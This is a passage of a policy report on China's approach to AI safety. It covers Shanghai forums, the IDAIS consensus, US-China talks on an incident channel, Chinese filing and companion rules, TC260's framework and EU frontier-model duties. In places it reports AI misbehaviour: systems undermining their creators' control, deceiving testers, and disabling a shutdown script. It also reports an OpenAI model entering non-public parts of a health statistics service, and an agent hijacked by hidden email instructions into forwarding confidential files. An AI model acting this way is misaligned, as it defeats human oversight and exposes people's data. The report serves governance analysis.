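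Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, attended in 2025, apparently on his first visit to China. Before the conference he met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, together with Andrew Yao and two former American technology executives. He later met Long Teng, a vice minister of science, and told him that AI must remain under human control. The official accounts of these meetings contain general remarks about balancing progress with safety but do not identify the risks discussed. Hinton's public speeches were mostly about loss of control, so he probably raised it in private too. Chinese leaders were evidently willing to be seen with one of the most prominent people warning about AI, but it is unclear whether he persuaded them.

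### The Shanghai Consensus

From 22 to 25 July 2025, just before WAIC opened, Hinton and other scientists held a smaller meeting in Shanghai, the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, one of CnAISDA's founding members. The meeting ended with a joint statement, the Shanghai Consensus.

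The signatories wanted frontier developers to show that their systems are safe. At present, outsiders usually have to find the dangers themselves, often after a model's release. The statement also called for global red lines on what AI systems may do, with a way to verify that developers respect them. A red line would forbid a particular action, such as a model copying itself to another computer without permission. Finally, the signatories called for investment in "safe-by-design" AI. Researchers in this field try to build systems whose structure prevents dangerous behaviour, so that developers do not have to train it out afterwards.

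Earlier IDAIS statements had placed the worst risks largely in the future. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They also saw growing evidence that advanced systems may in future deceive people and escape their control.

Besides Hinton, the signatories included Bengio, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI. Fu's signature is interesting because, as a former senior diplomat, she knows what Beijing is likely to tolerate. Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher who advises Elon Musk's company xAI, also signed, as did Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun.

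The statement from the meeting shows that some of the most senior people in Chinese AI, with good access to the government, will sign specific demands. Concordia AI sees the meeting as a sign of growing agreement between leading Chinese and foreign experts. The signatories did agree on a good deal, but most of them were likely to. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) says that Yao, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell started the dialogues in 2023 to address the risks of AI, so a scientist who thought those risks exaggerated would have had little reason to come. A survey of Chinese AI researchers would be needed to show how many of the Chinese signatories' colleagues agree with them.

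### Agents and cyberattacks in 2026

In April 2026 the same group met at the Royal Society in London and discussed more immediate dangers. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) summarises their statement, which called on countries to work together against AI-driven cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. The scientists warned that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skill could acquire some of a state's cyberattack methods within a year.

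Cyberattacks were also a major subject at WAIC three months later. Tse told Sixth Tone that he had heard more discussion in China about protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids, from frontier models. Many experts at the forums feared that attackers were advancing faster than society's defences. Attention had moved from the harmful text a chatbot might write to the harmful actions an agent might take.

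Concordia AI renamed its own event the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum. The speakers included Bengio, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen, the American social scientist Alondra Nelson and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. The agenda included open-weight models and recursive self-improvement, the subject of Zheng's slide a year earlier. During the conference, Concordia also launched a new version of its platform for monitoring frontier risks.

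Bengio also spoke at one of the conference's flagship forums. In a press release carried in Daily News' *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026), the organisers summarise his proposals as mandatory safety verification, standardised risk management and fair distribution of the gains from AI. Mandatory verification would go well beyond the prudence requested of leading companies in the chair's statement.

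CnAISDA held its closed session on frontier AI and critical infrastructure on 18 July. Yao opened it by naming misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion" as risks. The second presumably refers to agents that work for a long time without supervision. The third seems to mean that people who rely on AI gradually lose the ability to think for themselves, which is similar to the concern about preserving human judgment in the *Qiushi* essay. Yao also argued that countries should build trust through open methods, shared standards and tests that others can reproduce.

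Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) lists the main talks after Yao's. Xue Lan spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, Xu Wei about safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory about a model for rating how well an organisation manages safety. Despite the session's title, the account has no details about power grids, banks or hospitals. Members of delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India took part, as did science officials from foreign embassies.

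Zhou's 2026 presentation was more practical than his earlier ones. He proposed a single pipeline in which developers would test a model's capabilities, safety, behavior as an agent, and use of tools throughout its life. A chatbot that refuses to explain a cyberattack may still carry one out when someone gives it a command line and breaks the job into harmless-looking steps. A single test before release can also miss problems that a later update introduces.

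Paul Triolo, in his report with Graylin and colleagues, considered this one of the most interesting talks of the conference because Zhou approached safety as an engineer who builds frontier models rather than as a policymaker. The pipeline also supplies some of what the 45° law lacked by providing the repeated measurements a developer needs to know whether safety is keeping up, but it does not establish who may stop a release when the results are bad.

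Fudan University's governance centre released a report on the ethics and risks of artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Yang Qingfeng, of the university's philosophy school, led the writing team, according to Fudan's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026).

Graylin heard the clearest practical proposal at a session on cooperation over artificial general intelligence. The speakers borrowed from private international law, the rules that decide which country's law applies when a dispute crosses a border. These rules let countries deal with one another without adopting the same laws. Similarly, China and the United States could keep their own AI regulations and still agree on how to classify an accident, what to report and when a case is urgent. The precedent was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the American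 and Soviet navies used to avoid dangerous encounters while remaining enemies. Graylin likes the proposal because it does not require trust, but he doubts that Washington has the negotiators or the political support to carry it out.

### Who stays away, and what people avoid

Nobody named in Concordia AI's account of the 2025 safety sessions was then working at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Most of the Americans with industry experience had left their posts. Eric Schmidt, who proposed red lines for AI in a conversation at the main forum, had run Google, and Craig Mundie had led research and strategy at Microsoft. In 2024, Chris Meserole had represented the American laboratories indirectly as director of the Frontier Model Forum, their joint safety body. He told Concordia's audience that testers in different countries needed a shared vocabulary, so that a term such as "red-teaming"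 (attacking a system to find its faults) would mean the same thing everywhere.

The forums are limited in what they can achieve because the companies with the most capable systems did not attend in 2025. Scientists can agree that developers should prove their systems safe, but these companies were not there to accept the demand or explain why they would not.

Chinese developers were not especially prominent either. Concordia names only one person from a Chinese AI company, Zhu of StepFun, among the signatories of the Shanghai Consensus. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of the industry's commitments. In 2026 Graylin still found that Chinese laboratories largely left loss of control out of their priorities. The professors and institute directors who speak at WAIC are probably more worried than the people who build most of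 the models.

The organisers also emphasise agreement. The press release on the 2026 conference reports that experts "reached consensus" on open infrastructure and joint research. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (2025) promoted a research platform for "inclusive, consensus-based governance frameworks". AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, calls WAIC a "shopfront" where China presents its products and its ideas about governance in terms foreigners understand.

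Speakers sometimes disagree. At Concordia's 2024 forum, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who had served on a UN advisory body on AI, criticised risk-based regulation. She said China had chosen a strategy based on values and, as a "leading follower" in AI, needed laws that helped the industry grow. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of a Canadian think tank, presented a draft international convention on AI. Matt Sheehan thought national leaders might not be ready to agree on safety. He wanted experts in each country to compare their methods first, an approach he called "safety in parallel".

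Concordia's summaries of its 2024 forum and of the 2025 conference record no argument about censorship, although critics of Chinese AI policy consider it central to the official idea of safety. The closest thing in them is a proposal by Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen, to control models' "value orientations". He may have meant alignment, political content or both.

People are franker in private, but outsiders learn little about what they say. In 2025 Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua centres and two Oxford groups held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. Participants could repeat what they heard but not who said it. Graylin's private conversations in 2026 were much blunter than the public speeches. Several people told him that laboratories short of computing power were more likely to cut corners on safety, and blamed American chip controls.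 They want those controls lifted, so the argument suits them, but they are also admitting that safety testing is one of the first things a Chinese laboratory may give up. Others said they would cooperate with the United States but doubted it would keep its side of an agreement.

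## China at international summits and in talks with the United States

China has signed three of the four sets of voluntary declarations from the AI summits held between 2023 and 2026. It has agreed with the United States on human control of nuclear weapons, a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. As of mid-November 2026, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident.

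### The summit declarations

| Meeting | Main text | China | United States | United Kingdom | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Seoul Ministerial Statement | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
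| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | Summary by the co-chairs | Nothing to sign | Nothing to sign | Nothing to sign | Nothing to sign |

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether accidental or deliberate. They promised to study the risks together and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science, represented China. The next day the British government gathered a smaller group of countries and companies, without China, to agree on testing new models before release.

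The ministers at Seoul produced the most specific text of the summit series. Twenty-seven countries and the EU promised to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. Their examples included a model that gives substantial help to someone making chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI did promise to set risk thresholds, in a separate pledge for companies at the same summit.

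About 60 countries and organisations signed the Paris statement, which dealt mostly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and the market power of large companies. The British government, which had started the summits, refused to sign because it found the text too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech.

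The United States signed again in New Delhi, where severe risks had become a minor subject. The signatories supported wider access to computing power, training for workers, energy-efficient systems and a voluntary exchange of safety tools and benchmarks, all of which a government could endorse even if it thought the Bletchley warnings were exaggerated.

These signatures are weak evidence of how seriously any government takes severe risks. The United States endorsed thresholds in Seoul but rejected a much milder text nine months later, after a change of president. China did not sign the Seoul text, but the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own red and yellow lines the following year. The EU signed every text, including those that required very little of it.

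The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue in August 2025 as a forum for discussion and excluded military uses of AI from its mandate. Its two co-chairs summarise what governments say. China strongly supports the Dialogue. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told a press briefing in September 2026 that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, Xinhua reported. A year earlier, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

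### Chinese scientists in the international reports

Chinese specialists have worked on the main international surveys of AI safety since they began. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. For the 2025 edition, Zeng Yi sat on the advisory panel and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. Advisers comment on drafts, but Yoshua Bengio and the writing team decide what to publish, so when China nominates a panel member, it does not mean that the Chinese government accepts the findings.

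The report does reach Chinese policy circles, however. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank under the Ministry of State Security, cited it in May 2026 to argue that AI capabilities were advancing rapidly and that managing their risks had become a global issue.

Xue Lan and Zhang also helped organise the conference behind the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that scientists from several countries drew up in April 2025. The list covers ways to assess a system's risks, build systems that behave as intended, and monitor and control them after release. The organisers looked for research that competitors could share without losing an advantage, much as rival airlines exchange reports of near misses. Evaluation methods often qualify, although a very detailed test for biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon.

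### The 2024 talks and the nuclear statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held the only round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two governments issued no joint statement. According to their separate accounts, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology.

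Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement. This is plausible, but the leaders' offices could also have negotiated a single sentence without those talks. The newsletter adds that the two countries held no further formal discussion of AI risks until 2026.

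The Lima statement is narrow, since a country could keep a human in charge of the launch and still let AI interpret the radar data that person relies on. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He wants China and the United States to agree on specific red lines inside those systems and to bring in Britain, France and Russia. Britain and France had made a promise similar to the Lima statement with the United States in 2022, so Russia would be the important addition.

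### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of the agenda. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Anthropic's Mythos model had recently made this danger more vivid, and CICIR's essay mentioned the model by name.

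Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, hinted at a wider agenda when he called for a "race to the top" on safety and said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

The Chinese experts whose views Concordia AI collected around the visit mostly wanted something modest. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Sun's centre, called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and listed smaller steps:

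- technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI systems for safety
- exercises, held together or in parallel, on responding to AI risks
- talks on terminology and ways of classifying risk
- a way to communicate about AI incidents

Sun's list was longer and included employment, climate change and public health. Two governments could reasonably discuss these subjects, but if they cover all of them, they may have little time left for severe risks.

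Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would exchange test methods and incident reports on equal terms, but would not let itself be "folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers. Chinese companies want to protect all three, so an American negotiator could easily take her safety conditions for commercial ones.

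Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They took about four months.

### The incident channel

On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. They met during a round of trade talks led by Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry later called the discussion the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

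Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where he and Trump approved the channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the "next round" would take place in November, which would make sense if the Manhattan meeting was the first. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

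The two governments use different names for the subject of their talks. The White House calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use that term. China continued to call the forum an AI dialogue in its statements. The wording matters more in rules than in press releases, because a rule about "SI incidents" could cover nearly every AI accident if the term means AI in general, or none that has happened yet if "superintelligence" has its usual technical meaning.

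Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on staffing, the threshold for an alert, or what should happen after one.

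The same article describes an incident that shows why the threshold is hard to set. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might well have suspected American spies. A prompt call from Washington could have helped, but only if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and told the US government, American officials had been willing to admit it, and Chinese officials had believed them.

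### The November round

It is unclear whether the November round took place. At a press briefing on 8 October, reported by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a Bloomberg journalist asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department. The foreign ministry took part in the 2024 talks, so her answer suggests that another part of the government now runs the dialogue, most likely He Lifeng's trade team.

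Bessent gave the fullest account of the American agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that Trump and Xi's coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue.

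Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi asked for more communication and coordination on its safety risks and said that it must always remain under human control. The account does not mention a round of the dialogue. Officials may have met on the sidelines without announcing it, or the governments may have treated the leaders' conversation as sufficient.

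Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

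The other result, according to Bessent, was an agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described it as one of the main achievements of the trip. In a CNBC interview, covered in the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), he gave two versions of the promise. In one, humans take part in "any military decisions". In the other, no "major military operation" starts without a human. A drone that chose its own targets during an attack ordered by a general would violate the first version but not the second.

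Both governments' accounts had included the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen promise covers far more weapons, but the Chinese account does not mention it. Until Beijing confirms the promise or somebody publishes a text, it is best treated as Bessent's description of a conversation. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Are the talks worth having?

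Supporters of talks between China and the United States point to dangers that neither country can deal with alone. A criminal in a third country can use an American or a Chinese model to attack hospitals in both countries. Xiao Qian adds that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack, and both governments would then want to find out quickly what had happened. CICIR argues that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to bring other countries into an effective system.

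As with the Incidents at Sea Agreement, none of this requires the two governments to like each other. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them, and kept it through decades of hostility. Christopher LaRoche made a similar comparison in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He added that China and the United States still lack shared criteria for sending a warning and a common idea of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

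China has not always answered hotline calls, and an AI channel could fail in the same way. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing declined. Chinese officials tend to see such calls as a favour to withhold when relations are bad, which is when American officials consider them most useful. A working-level link between technical staff, with regular drills, would probably be more dependable than one that needs a minister's approval.

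Critics also suspect that Beijing wants the talks mainly to complain about chip controls. They have some evidence, since Chinese officials raised American restrictions in Geneva in 2024 and Xi did so less directly in his WAIC speech. The talks now take place alongside tariff negotiations, in which each side expects to trade concessions.

If China hoped to win relief from the export controls in this way, it had not succeeded by November. The American proposal for the incident channel excluded the controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened them again and extended them to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Washington also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" groups, according to China News Service, but said that the two sides were still in contact about the meeting.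 Xi went ahead with the meeting and still asked for coordination on safety. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the major disputes that remained. For now, the two governments can discuss safety without settling their dispute over chips, though China might later make the talks conditional on concessions.

Verification is a harder problem. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, but satellites cannot show whether a laboratory tested a model properly or whether a drone needs a human's permission to fire. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme in breach of it. An unverified promise could be worse than none if one side slowed down because of it and the other did not.

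This objection applies much more strongly to the military promise than to the incident channel. An American official who receives a warning about a runaway Chinese model can check the affected networks before acting. If no warning comes, the United States is in the same position as before the channel existed, provided nobody has relied on it. Exchanging test methods falls in between, since each side can try the other's tests on its own models but has to take reported results largely on trust.

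Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow even this. Bessent supports the channel, although he seems to accept most of the critics' premises. He describes some Chinese models as "dangerous", says that hackers already use them in cyberattacks, and argues that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

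## Laws and standards in China, the European Union and the United States

China has no general law on AI, but it has binding rules on whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public. These rules mostly cover the content of a chatbot's output, how companies label that output and how the chatbot treats children. China addresses severe risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control, mainly in advisory texts. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require companies to address severe risks, but these laws cover far fewer companies than China's binding rules.

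### Filing a chatbot with the regulator

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the central rule, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in July 2023. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the public are exempt. Providers of covered services must keep their models from producing banned content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful false information.

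A service with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation" also needs a security assessment and a filing. CAC reads this phrase so broadly that almost every public chatbot falls under it. The lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the result "dual filing". The company files its algorithm with the central CAC, as the makers of older recommendation systems also do, and files the generative service separately with the CAC office in its province. The second filing is the demanding one, and it usually goes like this:

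1. The company tests its model against the national standard for generative AI and writes a self-assessment.
2. It sends the provincial office this report, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents and try the model themselves.
4. They pass the application to the central CAC, which can ask for changes or more tests.
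5. If CAC approves, it adds the service to a public list and issues a filing number.

A company that merely builds an app on somebody else's filed model goes through a lighter registration.

The 2024 edition of the standard, a TC260 technical document, requires a company to draw at least 1,000 test questions from its bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A separate bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse 95% of them. Another 500 questions are ones it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. It may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a developer cannot pass by blocking every mention of politics.

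The current edition, from 2025, is formally voluntary. Its number starts with GB/T, the prefix for recommended national standards, whereas mandatory ones start with GB. But officials use it to assess companies' filings, so a company that ignored it would have trouble launching a product.

### Other binding rules

Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content with both a notice that people can see or hear and hidden data in the file that identifies the provider. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden data. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that CAC sanctioned ByteDance's video editor Jianying and image generator Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), labelling was one of the main reasons enforcement intensified that year. CAC does punish large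 companies, but an inspector can spot a missing label with only a phone, whereas finding out whether a model can help with a cyberattack takes specialists.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Its new clause on AI provides for state support for research, training data and computing power, and calls for ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it places no specific duties on companies. The higher penalties elsewhere in the law may matter more, since fines for the most serious violations now reach 10 million yuan (roughly $1.4 million).

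Chinese regulators also tightened the rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Most network operators now have four hours to report a serious one. The rules cover damage to networks and data, so a developer whose model tried to escape from a test would probably not have to report it unless the model broke into a system or leaked information.

The most detailed new rules concern AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from AI Safety in China, compares them with the draft of December 2025. The drafters narrowed the rules to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", which excludes tutoring bots and office assistants. They also dropped a requirement that a human take over the conversation when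 a user talks about suicide. The provider must instead take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact, which costs a service with millions of users much less than having staff take over conversations.

Protection for children became stricter. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. They need a parent's consent for users under 14 and must provide separate modes for different age groups. Scientific American contrasted the draft with Washington's "stuttering approach" to regulation, though California had already passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025.

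Most of these rules apply when a product reaches the public, but ethics review starts earlier. Under measures that the industry ministry and nine other institutions finalised on 2 April 2026, universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before work begins. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. These reviews could become a check on dangerous research, but much depends on standards that CAICT and another state institute have yet to write. A committee of employees may also be reluctant to stop their company's most important project.

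The courts add a further incentive. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) summarises an opinion from the Supreme People's Court on who is liable when AI causes harm. For generative AI software, the victim has to show both that harm occurred and that the provider was at fault. The official commentary says that developers and providers owe more care as a system becomes more autonomous, and the court is stricter about robots and other AI with a physical body.

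### The general law that has not arrived

China moved towards what MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* calls a "patchwork" of sectoral rules and technical standards, instead of the comprehensive AI law that many lawyers had expected in 2024. Legal scholars have written three draft AI laws of their own. Groups at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law each produced a full statute of about 30 pages. In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law" that would leave the details to later regulations.

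The Nanjing draft would prohibit uses of AI that harm national security, support terrorism, manipulate minors or carry out unlawful mass surveillance. Its high-risk category, much like the EU's, includes critical infrastructure, courts, hiring and health care. It also includes systems whose capacity for "social mobilization" or mass dissemination could cause systemic risk. Although independent scholars wrote the draft, this provision reflects the older concern with public opinion. AI Safety in China found strong momentum for a law among academics that spring, but it also found two articles in state media that called unified legislation premature or "not advisable".

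In November 2026 Chinese officials announced that they would speed up legislation and write safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable in the reports. The plan covers data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, and some coverage described it as unusually comprehensive on the danger of AI escaping human control. A standard for the development stage would fill a large gap, because the filing system applies only when a company wants to launch.

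### TC260's framework, from 1.0 to 3.0

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is voluntary, contains the fullest Chinese treatment of severe risks. Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework still serves as a benchmark for regulators. Its ideas can also become binding if TC260 turns them into standards and CAC then uses those standards to judge filings. In September 2025, version 2.0 of the framework explored ways to grade AI risks. By July 2026 there was a draft standard for grading the risks of AI applications, which China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) covers.

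Version 1.0 appeared on 9 September 2024, and Geopolitechs describes it as a "declaration" of goals and principles. It already mentioned nuclear and biochemical weapons, and AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. AI Safety in China judged its treatment of frontier risks "substantial". Version 2.0 was closer to a manual, with more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life, such as a way to roll a model back to an earlier version, checks on third-party tools, and logs of what a deployed system has done. It also proposed kill switches and shared databases of risks. Sheehan and Singer saw growing official concern about severe risks in this version, though they also noted the party's "unwavering focus" on information content.

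Version 3.0, from September 2026, reflects a year in which AI moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. TC260 sorts the risks into three classes:

- **Inherent risks** come from models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Examples are false answers, poisoned training data, and a model that deceives its testers or refuses an instruction.
- **Application risks** come from use, including misuse. This class has new detail on agents, robots and cyberattacks.
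- **Secondary risks** are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and the possibility that AI escapes human control.

Xi's WAIC speech used the same Chinese words for "inherent" and "secondary" as these definitions. Kristy Loke counted misuse among his secondary risks, but the committee puts it in the application class, which Xi did not mention. If Xi was following the committee's vocabulary, his "secondary risks" were closer to social disruption and loss of control than to fraud.

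Loss of control appears in all three classes of risk. A model that disables its shutdown script has an inherent defect, an agent that attacks a computer system to finish a legitimate task is an application risk, and an AI beyond anyone's control is a secondary risk. The committee takes the subject seriously but has no single rule on it, so a regulator who wanted one would have to assemble it from all three classes.

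The framework's preface goes further than the earlier summaries of Chinese policy. It describes AI as already showing a self-accelerating tendency towards recursive self-improvement, and says people need to watch whether the technology will advance beyond what humans can foresee and control. Zheng Nanning gave almost the same warning at WAIC in 2025. The principles that follow call for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic risks, but they also call innovation the "first priority", so companies that want to move fast can cite the framework too. The committee also lists countries that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software among the inherent risks, which is a complaint about American policy and has little to do with how models behave.

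The framework grades risk by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. The same model would pose a small risk if it marked essays in one school and a large risk if it dispatched electricity to a province. This approach is sensible, but it gives developers no number to check before training. European and American lawmakers instead use a threshold of computing power, which is easy to apply but doesn't account for how a system is used.

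The annex on agents takes up nine of the Chinese version's 48 pages, more than the other two annexes together. It follows a 90-page TC260 report from earlier in 2026, which identified 11 threats to agents and proposed eight new standards. Concordia AI, which covered the report in AI Safety in China, has joined TC260's new working group on AI safety. The framework groups the dangers of agents under permissions, planning, tools and memory. For example, an employee might ask an agent to sort one mailbox when the agent has access to the whole company's mail. If an attacker sends a message with hidden instructions, the agent could forward confidential files. The excess permission and the hijacked goal are separate faults, and fixing either would limit the damage.

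### The EU's duties for frontier models

The EU AI Act has separate duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, and for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments from July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Mills. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when these duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

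All providers of these models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). Their providers must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

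A voluntary code of practice fills in the law's details. Signatories assess the risks of CBRN misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the law. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model.

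The threshold can miss capable models. A common estimate of training computation multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, but it must first identify the model.

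### American state laws and federal policy

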